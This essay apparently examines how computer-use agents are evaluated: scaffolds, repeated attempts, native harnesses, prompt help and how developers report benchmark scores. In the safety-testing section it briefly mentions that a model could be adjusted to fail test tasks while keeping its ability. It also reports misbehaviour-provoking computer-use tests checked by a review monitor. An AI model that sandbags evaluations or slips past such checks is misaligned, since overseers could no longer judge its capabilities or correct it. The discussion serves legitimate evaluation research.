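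An agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, so extra attempts help less than they would if each were independent. If GPT-5 with Agent S3 had an independent 62.6 per cent chance of success on each attempt at every task, at least one of four attempts would succeed on 98 per cent of tasks. In practice, at least one succeeded on 74.7 per cent, and the score was 66.5 per cent after the judge chose one of the four attempts for each task. Extra attempts helped with tasks that GPT-5 could sometimes do, but it failed all four times on about a quarter of tasks.

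With ten attempts, 159 tasks had both successful and failed rollouts, so the judge's choice affected the result. According to OSWorld's checking scripts, the judge chose correctly on 78.4 per cent of these tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then inspected the apparent mistakes by hand and revised the judge's accuracy to 92.8 per cent, because some scripts accept only one of several valid solutions. But they describe rechecking only the choices scored as wrong. Scripts can also pass bad results, so 92.8 per cent is probably an overestimate.

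Some of the judge's mistakes came from the accounts it had read. In one case, the model that wrote them missed a minus sign and recorded a change of −17 in a photo's colour vibrancy as +17. In other cases, the judge favoured a rollout with a long, sensible-looking series of clicks over one where the coding agent finished the job in a single step.

Selecting among rollouts fits the competence argument well when GPT-5 judges its own, because the success still comes from GPT-5, which has had more chances and an opportunity to compare them. The fit is weaker when a stronger model does the judging. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also ran a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-30B, ten times in Agent S3. It averaged 33.3 per cent on a single run and 40.9 per cent when it wrote the accounts and judged them itself. With GPT-5 in both roles, the score rose to 51.5 per cent. The last 10 points or so came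 from GPT-5's judgement and shouldn't count as evidence of Qwen's hidden ability.

### Counting the computing

One GPT-5 attempt cost 72 cents on average, so ten cost about $7.20 per task before selection, for a gain of 7.3 points. When the total number of steps was small, one agent did better than several, because dividing the steps among them left each attempt too short to finish.

A minimal loop can also be set to use more or less compute. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats raising the step limit and including more past screenshots as two ways to increase compute, with settings of up to 100 steps and 8 screenshots. Comparing a low-compute bare run with a high-compute scaffolded run mixes the effect of the scaffold's design with the effect of the extra compute.

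Repeated sampling, which means making independent attempts and keeping the best, is a useful standard for judging how much agents gain from using more tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes text. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures improvement in Elo points, as used in chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Repeated sampling gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because if one batch of attempts is ten times the size of another, the larger batch is ten times as likely to contain the best attempt overall. Across four benchmarks and four agent systems, agents kept improving as they used more tokens, but their gains eventually slowed to the rate of repeated sampling or below it.

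This suggests a stricter version of the comparison that Kapoor and colleagues made with coding agents. Before crediting the design of a scaffold that uses ten times the computing, testers should check that it beats ten simple attempts with an equally good selector choosing among them. The smaller budget may still have hidden some of the model's ability, but the tester could then reveal it by running more attempts in the minimal loop.

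### Keeping track of a long task

Memory is a better candidate than clicking for a demand that hides ability, especially on long tasks. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, built a scaffold that takes the job of tracking progress away from the model that is doing the work. It divides a task into rounds, each with three roles:

1. A manager reads a record of what is finished and what remains, then sets one subtask. It can't see or operate the computer.
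2. An executor carries out the subtask. It starts with a fresh context, so its prompt doesn't fill up with old screenshots.
3. An auditor inspects the result without changing it. The manager marks work as complete only if the auditor's evidence supports this.

The same language model can fill all three roles. On OSWorld 2.0, which has much longer tasks, the scaffold raised the share of tasks that Qwen 3.7-Plus fully completed from 2.8 to 8.3 per cent. Its score with partial credit rose from 21.5 to 35.2 per cent.

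This comparison changed several things at once, so it is weaker support than it first appears for the idea that the minimal loop hides ability. The scaffold could send a subtask to an executor with a command line, while the baseline, which came from OSWorld 2.0's own developers, took single actions without one. The scaffold also used 3.6 times as many output tokens. The number of fully completed tasks rose from 3 to 9 out of 108, but the 95 per cent ranges, about 1 to 8 per cent and 4 to 15 per cent, overlap. On a set of 34 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 7 without the scaffold and 12 with it, and again only the scaffolded run had a command line.

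A fairer comparison comes from WeaveBench, whose 114 tasks mix on-screen and command-line work. Ma and colleagues ran Qwen 3.7-Plus in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, with and without their scaffold around it. With the scaffold, the share of tasks passed rose from 51.8 to 80.7 per cent. Command-line access can't explain the gain, because both runs had it, but the scaffolded run also used 2.3 times as many tokens. Claude Code is already far more than a minimal loop, so even a score from a good harness can understate what a model can do.

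One example shows how poor record-keeping can hurt a model's performance on work it is able to do. In a task examining network traffic, a dialog box stopped responding. In the ordinary run, the model detected this but went back to the same box for more than 400 steps. In the scaffolded run, the manager's record listed the failed attempt and the evidence still missing. Later executors collected that evidence, and the score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

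The gains were smaller on some short analytical tasks, and a few categories got worse. Ma and colleagues conclude that an audit can catch a wrong answer but can't give the model an ability it lacks. This is roughly what one would expect from the competence argument, since help with record-keeping should matter when a model loses track of a long job but make little difference when it can't do one of the steps.

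### Why safety testers look for the higher score

An underestimate is a particular problem when the test is meant to show whether a model could do harm. In its guidelines on elicitation, the evaluation organisation METR (2024) wants the final score to represent what people could get from the model with a plausible amount of further work. Someone might steal the model and train it further, and the many users of a public model will try approaches the tester never thought of. A developer could even adjust a model so that it fails the particular tasks in the test but keeps most of the underlying ability.

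METR therefore asks testers to use the best scaffold and tools available, including at least a command line and some way to manage long tasks. The minimal loop falls short of this. Testers then improve the system on a set of practice tasks and sort the remaining failures by how easily they could be fixed:

- Spurious failures have a simple remedy that works almost everywhere. Examples include breaking a simple formatting rule or submitting an answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. Testers should fix them or may count the run as a success.
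- Real failures have no obvious remedy, such as difficulty using information from earlier in a task. Testers should try to fix them on the practice tasks, then let any that appear in the final test stand.
- Tradeoffs have a remedy that helps with some tasks and may harm others. METR's examples include using a graphical interface where code would work better.

OSWorld's tasks are meant to test whether a model can operate a graphical interface, but METR counts unnecessary clicking as a fault that a tester may correct. For someone assessing risk, it usually doesn't matter how a model reaches a harmful result.

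Repeated attempts are more useful to an intruder than to an office worker, who needs a selector to tell a good spreadsheet from a bad one. Someone trying to break into a system often knows immediately when an attempt has worked. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts would give the intruder close to a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, unless the early failures set off an alarm. A single bare run would therefore greatly understate the danger the model poses.

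Aggressive elicitation can also overstate a model's ability. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that this happens when testers treat real failures as spurious. When METR published the guidelines, it hadn't yet done a full evaluation this way, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". The recommendations are a sensible way to find hidden ability, but they don't establish how much of it there usually is.

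Official guidance now allows for elicitation too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside testers on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. It says that testers should always score answers in the same way, but that how strictly they standardise prompts and settings should depend on the purpose of the test. Testers who want to know what a model is capable of will learn little from a prompt that suits it badly. Tests of agents are outside the document's scope, though the Network says that much of the advice applies to them.

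The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft for public comment on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary, voluntary guidance covering both language models and agent systems. According to the Network, the draft uses the term "performance optimisation" for elicitation.

The European Union also has a code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI. According to the Network, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter asks these companies to show that their evaluations are reproducible and have both internal and external validity. External validity means that test results carry over to real conditions. A bare score does well on reproducibility, but it does badly on external validity if the people the assessor worries about would use a better setup.

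### What ordinary users get

A heavily tuned scaffold can instead overstate ability, by producing a score that few people would see in practice. Ma and colleagues, for example, gave their WeaveBench agents full administrator rights, which a cautious company might refuse. Behavior Judge's prompt also includes some quite specific advice, such as a reminder that the agent must close Chrome's settings tab before changes take effect.

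Time is another problem. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed Agent S2 with GPT-4.1 on 37 OSWorld tasks. Planning and reflection took between 75 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the application. A bare model would also need some of that time, because planning includes deciding on the next action. Reflection, the separate check after each action, took 16 to 45 per cent by itself. An agent needed 12 minutes to double the line spacing of two paragraphs, which the researchers thought should take a typical user less than 30 seconds.

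Abhyankar and colleagues also wrote out human solutions to all 369 OSWorld tasks and compared 16 agents against them. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. The best one solved 42.5 per cent of the tasks, but scored only 17.4 per cent on the strictest measure of efficiency. Scaffolds have become faster since then. GPT-5 took about 39 minutes per task in Agent S2 and about 15 in Agent S3, which is still a long wait for a simple task such as copying two slides.

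The higher scores are still valid, since a task completed slowly and expensively is still completed. A more serious worry is that developers have fitted the scaffold to the benchmark, so that the gain would disappear on other tasks. METR suggests comparing scores on the practice tasks with scores on the final test, because a much higher practice score is a warning sign of this.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tested Behavior Judge with GPT-5 on two other benchmarks. Choosing among three rollouts raised Agent S3's score from 50.2 to 56.6 per cent on a set of Windows tasks, and from 68.1 to 71.6 per cent on Android phones, where they had to switch off the coding agent. Selection therefore helps beyond OSWorld, but it requires three attempts at every task.

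## The case for testing each model in its own harness

The case for testing each model in its own harness starts from how developers now make models, whereas the cases for bare testing and for elicitation both treat the model as existing before its harness. OpenAI, for instance, trains its models with fixed rules about what stays in the conversation and uses the same rules in its products. A common harness will match the training of some models but not others, so giving it to every model doesn't treat them equally.

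Even a very small mismatch between a model and its harness can ruin an attempt. Suppose a model has learned to give positions in thousandths of the screen's width and height. On a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen, it would give the position of a slide thumbnail at pixel (120, 610) as about (63, 565). If the harness treats those numbers as pixels, the click lands 57 pixels too far left and 45 too high, even though the model located the thumbnail correctly.

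People who hold this view disagree about how much of each model's own harness to use. Some would keep the loop thin but use each model's own action format and memory rules, so most of the argument for isolating the model still applies. Others would test the whole product, including any planner, tools and safety checks that come with it.

### Two settings in a puzzle game

OpenAI makes this argument on its own behalf in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize. Players have to work out the rules by trying moves, and the score depends on how few actions they need compared with people. The games wait for each move, and the model receives every frame as text, so the benchmark is very different from desktop work.

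GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent, and OpenAI's researchers attributed much of the low score to ARC Prize's harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the text a model produces before its visible reply. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. The harness also began dropping the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

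The researchers turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

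ARC Prize later ran a newer OpenAI model both ways on games it doesn't publish. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for OpenAI means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
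|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The best Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the best Standard run.

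ARC Prize changed both memory features together, but that row also offers a clue to which one helped. If the "none" setting really switches private reasoning off, there was little reasoning to keep, yet the score still rose by more than 60 points. In that case, better handling of the long game record seems the likelier cause.

ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models on equal terms. Every model gets the same minimal interface, with all the information needed to solve the game, and has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Its testing policy is to label the two kinds of result separately and to leave extra tools such as code execution off unless it declares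 them. Each score comes from a single run.

The experiment shows that the Standard harness holds Astra back, but not that it holds Astra back more than it holds back its rivals, which would have to be true for the comparison to be unfair. If better memory helped every model equally, the Standard harness would understate all their abilities but still rank them correctly.

Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent in that harness, against 30.16 per cent on ARC Prize's leaderboard. The higher figure is unverified. If it is right, Opus 5 gained more points than Astra did with a harness that Anthropic didn't write. The quality of the memory would then matter more than whether the model's developer supplied it.

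### One environment, a harness for each model

Desktop tests are more directly relevant to the question. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a platform that keeps the computer and the tasks the same for every model and changes only the harness. It covers 12 benchmarks on desktops, browsers and phones, including two that test only grounding. The platform has harnesses for 14 model families, and the researchers published scores for 15 models.

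Each harness puts the screenshot and history into its model's input format. It then translates the reply from the model's own action vocabulary into a set of clicks, drags and keystrokes shared by all the models.

The harnesses also differ in how many screenshots they keep. Those for GPT and Claude models keep all of them, while those for open-weight models, which anyone can download, keep between one and five. When a fifth screenshot arrives, the Qwen3.5 harness drops the previous four and starts again from the new one. A common harness would have to apply one rule to every model.

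Zhou and colleagues implemented each model's own loop for operating a screen but left out richer harnesses such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. CUA-Lite therefore follows the modest version of the native-harness view.

On 332 OSWorld tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 78.7 per cent, GPT-6 Astra 75.1 and the best open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, 59.2. Astra beat Opus by 8.6 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, a grounding test, but trailed it by 9 points on a set of Windows tasks.

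The column for OSWorld 2.1, a later version of the harder OSWorld 2.0, has no label to show whether its scores include partial credit. Opus 5 has 63.1 per cent, Astra 63.0 and one small Qwen model 0.3. The researchers used 99 tasks and, for most scores, one rollout per task. With one rollout each and no partial credit, completing one task would give 1.0 per cent, so a score of 0.3 would be impossible, and no whole number of tasks would give 63.1. The scores almost certainly include partial credit, so they should not be read as the share of tasks that a model finished.

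### The same setting, opposite effects

Zhou and colleagues also reran some models with different amounts of reasoning. For the GPT models in this table of OSWorld scores, "on" means medium effort:

| Model | Reasoning off (%) | Reasoning on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.3 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59.2 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9 | 48.2 |

With reasoning switched off for every model, Qwen3.8 scores 11 points higher than GPT-5.5, but with it switched on, GPT-5.5 leads by almost 27 points. The models have identical settings in both comparisons, and with 332 tasks, gaps this large are unlikely to be luck. This is better evidence for the third view than the puzzle games, because here the same choice helps one model and hurts another.

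Even with a native harness, someone has to choose the reasoning settings. Turning on reasoning lowered Qwen3.8's score on the desktop, where its rollouts became 53 per cent shorter, but raised its score on MobileWorld, a phone benchmark, from 32.5 to 63.2 per cent. The main results have reasoning off for nearly all the open-weight models and at medium effort for GPT and Claude. Different defaults would have changed Qwen3.8's standing on phones a great deal.

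The researchers tested memory on one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by giving it either the latest screenshot or the latest four. They conclude that one does about as well as four. That is roughly true with reasoning on, where the desktop score was 22.6 per cent with one screenshot and 25.9 with four, but with reasoning off the scores were 14.9 and 25.0. Written reasoning may make old screenshots less necessary by giving the model another record of what they showed. Increasing the resolution of a single screenshot from 1280 by 720 pixels to 1920 by 1080 also raised the score without reasoning, from 14.9 to 22.6.

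In CUA-Lite, Zhou and colleagues ran each of the 15 models in its native harness but didn't also run them all with one shared prompt and action format, so we can't tell from their scores how much each model gained from its own.

Their training experiment has a similar gap. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on successful rollouts by GPT-5.5, using the same harness for training and testing. With reasoning on, its desktop score rose from 27.1 to 44.8 per cent and its score on a browser benchmark from 14.8 to 60.0. Developers can clearly teach a model a great deal through a particular harness, but the researchers didn't test the trained model in a different harness, so the experiment doesn't show how much of that learning depends on the original one.

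### Scores that nobody can rerun

Zhou and colleagues write that most published scores come without a script that others can run, so readers can't tell whether a different score reflects the model or some undisclosed choice. They do not claim to have reproduced earlier results. They offer their own scores as a reference and supply the command that produced each one.

They also rebuilt OSWorld's desktop to use about a sixth of the memory, which makes repeated runs cheaper. Across 13 models, scores on the rebuilt version differed from the original by 2.7 points on average and 5 at most, and the rankings were almost identical.

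Repeated runs are necessary. In a separate round of tests on OSWorld, the specialised model EvoCUA-8B scored 42.8 per cent, against 35.6 in the main results. The settings may have differed between the rounds, but a gap of 7 points within one team's work is still a reason not to read much into small differences between teams.

### The whole system as the unit

Wiedmann and colleagues, whose four scientific coding tasks had no screen to operate, take the ambitious position that testers should evaluate the whole configurable system. An agent might have to find a published model that estimates the redshift of galaxies from images, for example, and write the code to run it. The researchers varied five parts of the setup:

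- the information given to the agent, from nothing extra to a full recipe
- whether it reasoned before acting, and whether it kept that reasoning for later steps
- how firmly the prompt told it to verify its answer
- a time limit of 5, 10 or 20 minutes
- the size of the language model

This makes 432 configurations. They ran each one five times per task, 8,640 runs in all.

Among genuine attempts, meaning runs that clearly beat a trivial answer, about 54 per cent of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration. Only the remaining 46 per cent came from differences between configurations. Averaging five runs divides the random part by five, so the share of the variance that reflects the configuration becomes

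0.46 / (0.46 + 0.54/5) ≈ 0.81

With single runs it is 0.46. The 54 per cent doesn't apply directly to a desktop benchmark, which removes much of this noise by averaging over hundreds of tasks. It is still a good reason to distrust a single demonstration of one agent beating another.

On the three tasks the researchers used to compare these effects, changing the information moved the average score by 1.5 to 1.9 times the usual spread between repeated runs, while changing the model moved it by 0.2 to 1.3 times that spread. But whether information matters more than model size depends on the ranges they chose. A full recipe is a very large hint, and the three models all came from the Qwen3.5 family. With Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered most and information came second.

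The way the parts combined is better evidence for the third view. Extra time made the small and medium models more likely to submit an answer but lowered their average score, while the largest model improved on both. Whether more time helps depends on the model, so a tester who sets one time limit for all models favours some of them. However, every model ran in a harness that the researchers wrote, so the study shows that configuration matters but not whether a developer's own harness is the best one.

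Commercial products are another reason to test systems. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic as explaining that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A company can buy that model only with one set of safeguards or the other, and the two products will respond differently to some requests.

The software around a model can greatly change its safety results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes a test of computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol had bad outcomes in 22.0 per cent of cases without Auto-review, a check that OpenAI builds into Codex, and 4.3 per cent with it. Claude Opus 5 had bad outcomes in 11.5 per cent without any such addition. OpenAI published no figure for Opus 5 with Anthropic's protections, so the results don't show which product is safer. A test that compares whole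 systems has to let every developer supply its own.

For its main comparison, OpenAI used a generic harness that works with both companies' computer-use tools, and called this the fair approach. CUA-Lite's method is similar.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic report their own scores

In September 2026, OpenAI announced OSWorld 2.0 scores of 72.6 per cent for Astra, 70.2 for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are each model's best results at any level of reasoning effort, with partial scoring, on the tasks in the benchmark's August version that work without internet access. OpenAI ran its own models in a research environment or through its developer API, and warns that ChatGPT may behave slightly differently. The OSWorld 2.0 team ran the Claude models with the official settings.

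On OSWorld 2.1, Zhou and colleagues found Astra and Opus 5 practically level, with Sol about 19 points behind. In OpenAI's figures, Sol trails Astra by 7 points. The version, task selection and reasoning effort all differ, so both results could be correct. In CUA-Lite, raising the reasoning effort alone increased Sol's score from 43.9 to 54.0 per cent.

OpenAI reported the effort level with its main results for GPT-6.1 Terra, a newer and cheaper model. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports a 15-point gain over the previous Terra at medium effort on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks. NewsBricks' *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra With 50% Lower API Pricing* gives 53.8 per cent on OSWorld 2.1 at low effort, without specifying whether scoring was binary or partial. Naming the effort level is more helpful than reporting the best result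 from several levels, because a buyer can choose the same setting and know roughly what it costs.

Anthropic made a different kind of change when it tested Claude Fable 5.1, the model before Fable 5.2. According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, the tests described in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 used modified OSWorld 2.0 tasks and modified grading. OpenAI is a competitor, but Vellum, a software company, also describes Anthropic's result as "scored two ways".

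The argument for native harnesses justifies giving a model familiar tools and memory, but not changing the tasks or the grading, because that alters what counts as success. There can still be good reasons to repair a task or a checking script, as XLANG Lab's two months of repairs to the original OSWorld showed. A developer that makes such a change should also publish the score under the official rules, so that readers can see how much the change affected the score.

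Even when a developer discloses a difference in harness, news coverage can leave it out. OpenAI's announcement lists Astra's 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the same row as Sol's 7.8 per cent, with a footnote explaining that Astra ran in a different harness. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage repeated the comparison without the caveat. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement on 7.8.

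### Credit, choice and change

Native testing makes it harder to tell how much of a score is due to the model. In the notation of the isolation argument, each score contains *M* + *S* + *MS*, where *M* is the effect of the model, *S* is the effect of the harness and *MS* is the effect of the fit between them. If every model has a different harness, comparing their scores can't separate these three effects.

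An office manager doesn't need to know how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the harness, since the company will buy the two together. Researchers do, but they can run one model in two harnesses, as ARC Prize did, or compare models that share a native harness. In CUA-Lite, the Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 27.0, 38.6 and 48.9 per cent on OSWorld. They used the same harness, so the improvement must come from the models or from how well each one suits the harness.

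The credit for a score also can't be fully divided between model and harness, because a setting's effect depends on the model. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.5's score by 23 points and lowered Qwen3.8's by about 15. A common harness therefore shows how models compare under one choice of settings, but it doesn't isolate each model's own contribution either.

A more serious worry is that developers will choose test conditions that favor their own models. Taking the best result from any effort level inflates the score even if no one intends it to. Suppose five effort levels are equally good, and each score varies independently by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The best of the five scores will then be about 3.5 points too high on average.

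Developers could go further and tailor a harness to the benchmark. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-made harness and zero on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize originally insisted on one prompt and no custom harness because it wanted to measure the AI's intelligence, not the engineers'.

According to the technology blog Noqta, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet would forbid harnesses made to solve the benchmark but allow general settings that every API customer can use. Under this rule, a developer could use retained reasoning and compaction but not a list of moves for a known game. The developer could still pick the most favourable of its general settings, so someone else should fix the settings beforehand and run the test.

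Harnesses also change after the test. With Astra's launch, OpenAI updated Codex to make computer use faster. It reports that tasks on Mind2Web, a web benchmark, now finish 1.9 times as fast as with Sol in the old Codex, a speedup that reflects both the new model and the new harness. OpenAI also added an optional way for Astra to keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session, and planned to make it the default within weeks. Customers using "Astra in Codex" before and after that switch would have the same model with a different memory system.

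OpenAI announced those changes, but a company could make smaller ones without telling anyone. To deal with this, testers can record the date and version and keep a copy of the harness, as CUA-Lite does for its own code, but they can't copy a harness that runs only on the developer's servers. Even with the Provider Adapter, ARC Prize can't read the private reasoning that passes from one move to the next, whereas the notes in the Standard harness are open to inspection. An outside tester can repeat such a run later but can't be sure it is still the same system.

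## Whether a minimal prompt treats models alike

With any harness, someone has to write the prompt, and even a short prompt involves choices that affect the score. A prompt can supply interface facts, meaning the available actions, the reply format and how to stop. It can give working advice that would suit almost any task, such as checking the result or trying another approach after a failure. It can also contain site knowledge, meaning information about the particular program, website or task.

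One WebArena task shows how each of these affects a test. The model starts in the back office of an online shop and has to name the best-selling product of 2022. OpenAI published its prompt for this task in *CUA eval extra information* (2025), a note on how the company tested its Computer-Using Agent, a model trained to operate a screen.

The interface facts include the exact form of the answer, including the lack of a space after "Answer:". A model that found the right product but replied in an ordinary sentence would score zero. If the prompt didn't specify the format, the task would partly test whether the model can guess how answers are marked.

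The prompt includes advice to keep going until the model finds the answer and not to ask the user anything. A model that persists after reading this may or may not have persisted without it.

The site knowledge includes instructions for opening the shop's reports: open the Reports menu, choose a type, set the options and click Show Report. The model must still choose the right report, set the dates and read the table, but it no longer has to work out how to reach the reports, which was a good part of the task.

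### Three benchmarks, three amounts of help

OpenAI used a separate prompt for each WebArena website, explaining that the model lacked knowledge of these sites and needed to know what form the answers should take. Specifying the answer format is hard to object to, but giving the model information about the sites means the score measures the model and that information together.

The note names the STeP paper as its inspiration. OpenAI's prompt for the Reddit copy contains STeP's shortcut for reaching a user's profile, so Kapoor and colleagues' objection to STeP's score applies here too. Some tips concern the benchmark more than the website. For example, the prompt for GitLab, a site where programmers store code, includes a tip that only someone who had seen the tasks would think to write: when a task mentions the branch "main", it often means "master".

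For OSWorld, OpenAI gave the model the same tips on every task. The tips covered passwords and disabled tools, and OpenAI advised the model to copy and paste text instead of retyping it. OpenAI also invited the model to stop and say so if it thought a task was infeasible. This could affect scores, because some OSWorld tasks are impossible and OSWorld's own prompt discourages models from declaring tasks infeasible. For WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites, OpenAI supplied only the question.

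OpenAI also moved OSWorld's dock, the strip of program icons, from the left of the screen to the right because this helped "slightly". It allowed the model up to 200 steps. The note has no results without the website tips or with the dock in its usual place, so readers can't tell how much the tips or the move helped. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing all this, but it gave the same model quite different amounts of help on each of the three benchmarks.

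### Telling the model what a person would be told

A reasonable standard is parity, which means telling the model whatever a human tester would be told. This settles easy cases such as the password, which a person using the OSWorld computer would need, and the date, which a person would already know. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) puts a fixed date in every prompt so that deadlines make sense. Parity must mean equal information rather than equal wording, because a model has to know its commands, while a person doesn't need clicking explained.

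The standard also excludes some help that a tester might overlook. Bedi and colleagues built 135 hospital-paperwork tasks on imitations of a patient-record system, two insurers' portals and a fax service. They tried a plain task description, then one with added guidance on using the portals. The guidance consistently raised success, and they used it for their main results. But their published example labels certain tabs "[EVALUATED]" and tells the agent to visit them in order. A new clerk might well get directions to the tabs, but wouldn't be told which visits are scored.

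Parity is harder to apply when the people have had training. *SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on Salesforce, software that companies use to manage customer records. The people who checked the tasks had to learn the basics of Salesforce and pass a test, then read an article explaining the correct steps. Parity with them would mean giving the model the article, but an untrained new employee would have only the request. A tester who appeals to parity therefore has to say which person they are comparing the model with.

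### Salesforce with and without a guide

Dai and colleagues tried something close to both. They interviewed Salesforce users, wrote 60 task templates and filled in each one five ways to make 300 tasks. In one condition, the agent received only the request. In the other, it also received two demonstrations, short plans that GPT-5 had written from recordings of people at work. For two of the five tasks in each template, one of the plans was for that exact task, while for the other three the plans covered similar tasks.

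The browser agents could choose a button by its number, while the desktop agents saw only a screenshot and had to give a position. These are the shares of tasks solved:

| Agent | Request only (%) | With demonstrations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Browser: GPT-5 | 51.3 | 53.9 |
| Browser: o3 | 45.7 | 50.0 |
| Browser: Claude 4 Sonnet | 34.7 | 46.2 |
| Browser: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 | 46.2 |
| Desktop: GPT-5 in Agent S2.5 | 39.0 | 40.4 |
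| Desktop: Claude 4 Sonnet | 27.0 | 47.7 |
| Desktop: OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 16.0 | 28.9 |
| Desktop: UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 2.7 | 9.2 |
| Desktop: OpenCUA-7B | 0.7 | 5.4 |

The two columns don't quite match, because the percentages with demonstrations fit a total of about 260 tasks, not 300. When both scores are calculated on the same tasks, using the relative changes that Dai and colleagues report, desktop Claude rose from about 31 to 48 per cent, while GPT-5 in Agent S2.5 stayed at about 40.

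Claude therefore went from about 8 points behind to about 7 ahead. The final lead could be due to chance, but it is harder to attribute to chance the difference between Claude's gain of more than 16 points and the other model's gain of less than one. A company that planned to give its agent a manual might have chosen the wrong system if it had relied on scores from tests that gave the models only the request.

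Even with a plan for the exact task in its prompt, Claude succeeded only 48 per cent of the time, about as often as with plans for similar tasks (47 per cent). This suggests that the plans helped mostly by teaching it how to navigate Salesforce. They did not fix inaccurate clicking, which Dai and colleagues name along with poor planning as a main cause of failure. In one task, Claude had to press an arrow button to add an item, but it clicked the word "Add" instead.

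A human plan can also be worse than the agent's own. In one task, an agent without the human plan went straight to the Reports tab. With it, the agent searched for the page through a menu of applications, because the person who made the recording had done so.

### Changing only the words

*HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) tested how much each kind of prompt content matters by removing one paragraph of the prompt at a time, on tasks that did not involve a desktop. Removing the general guidance lowered the score by 2 to 5 points across three runs. Removing the guidance about the type of task lowered it by 16 or 17 points, from about 65.

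General advice can favour some models even when its average effect is small. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested the effect of reminding coding agents to verify their work. On one benchmark, MiniMax-M2.5 gained 12.5 points with the reminders, while GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each lost 12.5. The identical changes suggest a small number of tasks, so the figures are rough. On another benchmark, similar reminders helped Qwen3.7-Max.

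The value of site knowledge depends on what the model has already learned. *MatToolBench* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested ByteDance's Doubao-seed-1-8 on materials-science software with and without hints. Without hints, its success rate fell from 25 to 5 per cent on JADE, a program for analysing X-ray data, and from 20 per cent to zero on a microscopy program. Each program had 20 tasks, so each drop amounts to four tasks. JADE opens with a dialog box that blocks the user from loading a file, and the hints had prepared the model for this. On OPTIMADE, a materials database with well-documented commands, Doubao scored 70 per cent with or without hints.

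Wu and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 draw figures in the plotting program OriginPro. The model exported 9 of 16 figures with full support and 3 with none. But in the condition without support, the testers also didn't open the program's code editor at the start, so the hints in the prompt weren't the only difference.

The best evidence from ordinary desktop tasks comes from Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. They rewrote OSWorld's instructions to say more clearly what the checking scripts would accept, while leaving out details that would make the tasks trivial. They ran each task three times. In a further experiment, they turned the attempts into a plan, added it to the prompt, and then revised it after another set of attempts. The average success rates were:

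| System | Original wording (%) | Clarified wording (%) | Clarified, with revised plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 57.6 | 68.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8 | 55.5 | 56.3 |

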